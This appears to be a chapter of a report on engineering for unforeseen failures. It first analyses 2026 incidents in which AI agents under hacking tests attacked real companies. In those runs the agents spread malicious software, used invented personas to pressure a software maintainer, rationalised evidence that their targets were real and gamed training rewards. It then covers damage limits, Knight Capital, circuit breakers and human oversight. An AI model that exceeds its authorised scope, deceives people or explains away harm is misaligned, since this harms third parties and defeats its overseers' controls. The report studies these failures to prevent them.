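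Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair, but knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless would help in judging the on-call staff.

The account of who knew what in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and outsiders have not settled the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators say that the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their remit.

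OpenAI also used software to read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run this software on the tests involved. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company has improved its monitoring since the attack, so the version it had in July might have done less well.

### Anthropic: a connection that nobody knew about

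OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which an agent could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six runs.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application,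 then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In every case, the agent was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the access until the July review.

Anthropic wrongly assumed that the tests were isolated and told the agents so in the prompt. An agent that came across a real company had therefore already read that it could not reach anything real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was not real, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

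The first search missed the January case. It covered runs in which Anthropic believed an agent could have reached the internet, but mistaken beliefs about internet access had been the original problem. An AI agent did much of the searching and overlooked a set of runs that also had an internet connection. Staff found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, which was preparing to investigate.

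Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although the reviewer was a model from the family under investigation.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a person who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking whether the test computers could reach the internet would have been far easier.

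For a designer's purposes, this failure was unlisted rather than ignored, because nobody seems to have considered its three causes together. The test was connected to the internet, the prompt wrongly described it as offline, and the model dismissed evidence of the connection. The open connection belongs on any security engineer's list of risks, but it alone would have done no harm if the agents had stayed with the fictional target. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the third problem. An earlier model had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and another had rationalized fixing prices in a business exercise.

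### The UK AI Security Institute: an old judgement about new models

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, including some aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

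In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept proposed changes, then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

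Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew that its agents had internet access. It had provided this so that they could download tools and the test would resemble what a skilled attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

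The false assumption was that conditions safe for weaker models would also be safe for stronger ones. Ariane's engineers made a similar mistake when they relied on a safety margin from a slower rocket. In this report's terms, AISI had listed internet misuse and, based on outdated evidence, judged the risk small enough to accept. It had not listed the possibility that an agent would use the connection to deceive real people, because it had not anticipated this.

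AISI also had recent warnings. On 21 July, it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack the same day, and Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July. The unsanctioned behaviour at AISI began on 25 July. Four days is not long for a public body to change its procedures, and cheating on a test usually invalidates only the result. Still, AISI could have considered whether to delay giving agents an open connection.

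AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had gone on for up to three days, because AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself. In *Control, ownership, perspective*, Ciaran Martin criticises all three organisations for not fully monitoring their agents in real time.

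Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These figures don't give a reliable rate for such behaviour because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. If it had not, far fewer runs might have involved unsanctioned actions.

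On 4 August, the day AISI disclosed the incident, a second outside testing organisation also reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had tried to get into other people's systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Researchers had thought about agents escaping from tests. In March, AISI had released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the isolated computers in which testers run them. METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. "Agent exceeds its limits" was therefore a known hazard, like "robot hits worker" on the warehouse's list, but it was too general for anyone to work out which test to run.

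Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was simulated or real. Building one deliberately would have been odd, because an unsolvable exercise is useless for measuring skill.

Yet impossible tasks turned out to be important. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%) in the company's own runs. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which made its exercise appear to have no legitimate solution. Apparent impossibility cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

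The length of the runs also mattered. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI found that the more its agents reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. A tester who gives a model an hour and a solvable problem may see only good behaviour.

The training records contained better clues. OpenAI went back to them after the attack and found that one of the runs behind the research model had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. In one case, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time directly, and the training software counted this as success. This kind of behaviour became more common as training went on.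 The records were available before the attack, but nobody had searched them for it.

After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, in which a misconfigured exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. That is a big improvement but still a poor result, because at a 30% rate, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of including at least one such action.

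The 30% figure is hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might be more careful with real companies. But some of the improvement could have come from models that behaved better because they recognised a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

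Anthropic found that adding exercises designed to teach good behaviour made models less likely to reason in this biased way on a separate test, which is some evidence that training helps. But it could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, so it is harder to be confident that the cause has gone.

Newer models are not always safer. In September, AISI found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, because a model can break fewer rules in total while breaking one rule more often.

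### Misconfiguration or misbehaviour?

In its July account, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) On this reading, people set up the tests badly and the agents did what they were told.

There is good evidence that the test conditions contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's prompts told the agents to attack something, gave false information about the internet and never said which systems were off limits. Anthropic thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. When its researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its ordinary products could reduce its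 models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. They interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they pursued the task recklessly even when this could do harm.

The strongest evidence came from replaying the Mythos 5 run with changes. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, which suggests that it had not attacked only because it thought everything was simulated. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which had no half-finished attack to justify and were much more likely to recognise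 a real system.

The other two models were less worrying but still at fault. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never checked. The research model stopped its attack, but this may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the run.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI, reached a similar view. It found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows that nothing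 is real.

Being told that a task is a simulation is not much of an excuse for a model that ignores clear signs that it is real, even though testers do fill their simulations with realistic details. Similarly, if a prop gun on a film set comes in a box labelled "live ammunition", the person handling it is expected to check it, even if someone has called it a prop.

The excuse is even weaker for OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. One hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent gave it permission without the authority to do so. Other agents in the same test environment refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data, so the environment alone can't explain why some agents attacked.

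Anthropic's reconstruction supports the same conclusion, because Mythos 5 did serious harm far more often than newer models in the same exercise. OpenAI's comparison shows that changing the instructions and software around a model can also make a very large difference. Both readings are therefore right about the causes, and either closing the connection or using a more cautious model would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

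However, they have different implications for the future. If bad test design were the whole problem, better-isolated tests would solve it, but many agents need internet access to do ordinary work. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary work because its customers do not normally tell Claude to attack anything and its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. That seems reasonable for these attacks, but it is less reassuring about the underlying habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, which had already appeared in a business exercise that involved no hacking. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

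### What the organisations changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed its internal version of the test. It also paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that stage was still on hold in late August. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in that stage or in tests.

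OpenAI's most useful change may be its new rule that, after the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert was rated serious enough, someone would have to show that it was safe to continue. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for increasingly dangerous ways to finish it.

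Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and set requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also added the misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. When it tested its monitors on records of the incidents, those that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But an AI monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the attack was simulated.

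AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that most testing could resume after AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started to monitor tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in AISI's hacking tests. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

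METR has urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine all four of its cases for an initial eight weeks, which could be extended. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so the most detailed account of why Claude attacked real companies is still Anthropic's own.

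## How can a design limit harm from failures nobody predicted?

A designer can also ask how much damage a system could do before something stopped it, whatever the cause. This question covers failures that hazard analysis misses because nobody thought of them, and failures that testing misses because they didn't occur during the test. Daniel Hawke, an enforcement official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recommended this approach to stockbrokers in 2013, after a software fault nearly bankrupted one of them. He said they should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch*.

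It is often easier to work out how much harm a system could do than to predict how it will fail. The people who wrote a warehouse's ordering program may never guess that it will misread a decimal point, but they know how many orders it can place in a minute and how much money is in the account.

### How far a failure can spread

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do while failing, before a person can correct it. Scharre illustrates the idea with four weapons that attack radars. Suppose they all use the same sensor and software, which sometimes mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one.

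Four weapon designs with equally unreliable software can differ greatly in the damage they could do. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen, so it can hit only one wrong target, and only if that target is close to the right one. The Harpy, a small aircraft that destroys itself when it attacks, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can still hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could search for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone needed a person's approval before each shot, that person could stop it after one mistake.

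Scharre adds that militaries should count every weapon of the same type in use, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. His reasoning can be written as a rough upper limit:

harm ≤ systems failing together × actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until they stop

Suppose the ordering program places 1,200 unwanted orders a minute, each wasting $50, and a manager stops it after five minutes. The loss is $300,000, or $3 million if ten warehouses run the same program. A limit of six orders a minute would cut the loss to $1,500 per warehouse. The designers could also hold each order for half an hour so that staff could cancel it, which would reduce the average waste per order. They could shorten the failure by having the program stop automatically when its spending jumped, or limit the number of warehouses affected by installing new versions in one warehouse at a time. None of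 these measures requires anyone to know why the program failed.

A limit works only if the failing system cannot get around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through a shared internal service. A spending cap set by the warehouse's bank is therefore safer than one in the program's own settings.

### Knight Capital: a limit that stopped nothing

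On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. News reports often cite the company's first estimate of $440 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter without retesting the old function. In July 2012 it added new code that reused the switch that had turned on the old function, but a technician forgot to install the new code on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server received 212 orders with the switch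 on, so it ran the old function and kept sending small orders even after the customers' orders were complete. This resulted in 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Hardly anyone could have predicted that sequence, but an enforced limit would have contained the harm anyway. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, so staff had to remember the figure and notice that the account had passed it.

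If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of those positions, and 7% of $2 million is $140,000. Even a stop that took a full minute would have kept the loss to around $10 million.

Knight had some of the other usual safeguards, but they failed too. It installed the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time, beginning on 27 July. But the exchange's new service did not start until 1 August, so the problem could not appear during the early stages. When the trouble began, staff followed a standard remedy and returned the seven servers that had the new code to the previous version. That version contained the fault, so those servers began to misfire as well. Disconnecting from the market would have been safer, but Knight had no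 procedure for deciding when to do that.

Staged release works only if the first users use the new part and somebody checks the results before the next stage. Each stage also has to be large enough to reveal rare flaws. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 orders, a trial of 1,000 orders has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months and watching for misuse between releases. It could have withheld the largest version, but it could not have recalled the smaller ones, because people had already downloaded them.

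Reversing trades afterwards did little to help Knight either. Exchanges can cancel trades made in obvious error, but they did so for only a handful of the 154 stocks involved. The people on the other side of a trade may have acted in good faith and already spent the money. After an earlier crash, the futures exchange operator CME Group (2010) called for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades to cancel.

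### Learning from the small failures

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data left over from a weekend test, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check for leftover test data and restricted the system involved, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow.

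A small accident shows which limits are missing, so an incident report is more useful if it covers both what caused the harm and what would have stopped it sooner. Knight's 2011 report could have led to an automatic stop on every trading system, which would also have applied to the 2012 fault.

People also have to report the incidents. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. This gives pilots a reason to describe near-misses that nobody else noticed. An AI company has a reason not to report an incident if it expects bad publicity or a lawsuit.

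Error reports can't limit harm if nobody reads them. Before the market opened on the day of the 2012 failure, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails about an error in the program. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts.

### Halting a whole market

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically stop all trading for a while if prices fall too far. American exchanges introduced them after a crash in 1987.

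On 6 May 2010 the main American share indexes fell by about 9% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a program selling futures, contracts whose price follows the stock market. The program ignored price and time, and it completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours. Other trading programs reacted, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. The cause is disputed. Scharre notes that US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and that independent research points to several factors.

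The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a 10% fall. But at 2:45 p.m. an automatic rule on CME's futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and the price began to recover, although the original program kept selling for about six minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME credits the pause for the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing suggests the pause helped. Many individual shares still kept falling for several more minutes.

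Regulators then lowered the thresholds. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares.

Regulators approved the new market-wide rule in 2012, but it first halted trading in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and trading firms, examines the four halts.

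| Date in 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The exchanges halted trading on time in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. Prices became less erratic after trading resumed, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But CME had to halt its futures by hand, about a minute late, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts before it did.

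Some experts had feared that traders would rush to sell before a circuit breaker closed the market, pushing prices towards the level that triggers it. The Working Group found no evidence of this. On 11 March, for example, the index fell 6.07% and then turned back. Research by the exchanges' trade association also found that traders held back just before the halts, according to Global Trading. Investment Executive reports that the research found a drawback too, since the gap between buying and selling prices widened afterwards.

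Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts, and neither could show what would have happened without them. The market was also reacting to real bad news in March 2020, and a crash caused by faulty software would be a harder test. The results show that exchanges can stop an enormous automated system within seconds without obvious harm, but not that a market-wide halt would catch every runaway program. Knight's trades helped move 37 stocks by more than 10% without pushing the whole market anywhere near the threshold.

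Finding the right threshold took decades. The original rules halted trading after a fall of a fixed number of points, which became a smaller percentage as share prices rose. In October 1997, even after the exchanges had raised the number, a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading. A second halt the same afternoon closed the market early, and the SEC's staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low. The exchanges raised the first one to 10%, which proved too high in 2010. They could tolerate these mistakes because a badly timed halt usually just costs money. The designer of a new AI agent has no such history to learn from, and the right limit may change every time the agent improves.

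### Do extra layers multiply safety?

Designers often combine several safeguards so that a failure must get past all of them. This helps much less if one cause can disable them all, as with the taxi's two bumper sensors. Software designers seem able to avoid this problem by having separate teams write different programs for the same job and having a computer take a majority vote of the results.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification and did not discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

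The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The students had made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot a possible arrangement. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced programmer's work contained several of the common faults.

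Knight and Leveson's tables also show that a vote among three programs would have made failures about 19 times rarer. On average, a single program would fail on about 700 inputs in a million, while at least two of three programs picked at random would fail together on about 37. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 1. Voting would still have been worthwhile, but an engineer who multiplied the probabilities would have expected it to make failures more than 600 times rarer.

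The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to others. Later work suggests that shared faults are hard to remove. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would not greatly reduce them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Voting again improved reliability on average.

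Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most critical systems, experiments can't show whether layers fail independently, because the failures are too rare to observe. It is safer to choose layers that work in different ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked despite its faulty software because they did not depend on it. A second AI model that checks the first one's work is a weaker layer, especially if both learned from similar data.

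### When a safeguard adds risk

Adding safety layers can make a system more dangerous. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons. The paper discusses proposals to hire more guards for nuclear sites, but its reasons apply to machines too.

A part added for safety may itself cause an accident. Each new guard, for instance, is another person who might help thieves. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added late in the design of the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

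Adding a spare can increase risk if the spare itself can fail in a way that destroys the whole system. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and that on each flight an engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 101 in 100,000. A second engine cuts it to about 2.1 in 100,000, because both are very unlikely to stop on the same flight. A third raises it to about 3 in 100,000, because it adds another chance of an explosion, and the risk of every engine stopping was already very small.

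Sagan's other two reasons concern people. When several people share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks. For example, a company that adds a monitor to its AI agents and then gives them access to more systems may end up no safer than before.

### The person watching

A human supervisor is the most common safeguard against the unexpected. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In the first case, the system misidentified a British jet as a missile, and the operator accepted the identification and approved the shot. An army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

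Scharre still regards the Patriot's operators as a useful safeguard. They failed to prevent the first mistake, but they could stop the system from repeating it. He also argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same error at once, as identical machines might. That is probably right, but Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes far more often than chance would suggest, even though they worked separately. Crews who have all learned to trust the same machine may also make the same mistakes.

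Experiments confirm that people rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually pointed out problems. When it missed one, these students responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it.

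Adding a second person may not help. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem or follow bad advice, which fits Sagan's point about shared responsibility.

Supervisors may also need time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control when they felt ready. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and in the slowest case the car would have travelled half a mile. The drivers were in no danger and had no need to hurry, and other studies that include emergencies give an average of about three seconds. But a worst-case design should allow for the slowest drivers, and even three seconds is too long for a program that makes more than a thousand trades a second.

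Defenders of human supervision reply that these results come from badly designed jobs. Watching a machine that almost never fails is tedious, and nobody does it well for long. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues (1996) found that people became better at noticing automation failures after briefly doing the task by hand. In Skitka's later experiment, warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but they still missed problems the computer had not mentioned.

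Scharre describes an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Software tracks the shells, aims the gun and avoids friendly aircraft, while a person decides only whether the target is really a shell and the sky around it is clear. This is a much better job for a person than watching a screen in case something goes wrong, but it suits systems that can wait for an answer. If a system cannot wait, an automatic limit has to stop it first, and the person can then work out what happened.

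### What the limits cost

Every limit makes a system less useful. An ordering program restricted to six orders a minute cannot cope with a real rush before Christmas. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval, because a person could not approve each shot quickly enough during a large missile attack. Requiring approval would remove the danger of the weapon firing by mistake, but would leave the crew exposed to the more likely danger of being hit by a missile. Armed forces instead limit the risk by using these weapons mainly to defend places where people on site can physically switch them off.

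Automatic cut-offs also cause false alarms. Suppose a cut-off stops the warehouse's ordering program by mistake once a month, costing $2,000 in late deliveries each time, or $24,000 a year. If the program would otherwise go out of control once in 20 years and waste $300,000, the cut-off saves at most $15,000 a year on average, so it isn't worth having. A looser cut-off might stop the program by mistake only once a year, but let it waste $30,000 when it does go out of control. That cut-off would cost $2,000 a year and save $13,500 on average. Frequent false alarms do further harm because staff learn to override the cut-off without checking why it was triggered.

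A fallback that is safe in one system can also be dangerous in another. Swedish railways once used two separately written programs to control signals, and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. This works because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so when two programs disagreed about the flaps on the Airbus A310, the system disconnected and the pilots landed using a backup procedure. Driverless cars fall between trains and aircraft, as the Cruise and Uber accidents showed.

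The choice is hardest for an armed drone that loses contact with its operators. Scharre describes three options: the drone can attack only targets that a person has already approved, it can also fire in self-defence, or it can choose new targets itself. He thinks limited self-defence may be justified, but finds the case for letting the drone choose its own targets much weaker. A drone that never fires back may be easy to destroy if an enemy can jam its radio. But if a software fault caused the radio failure, the same fault may also have affected the drone's ability to recognise an attack.
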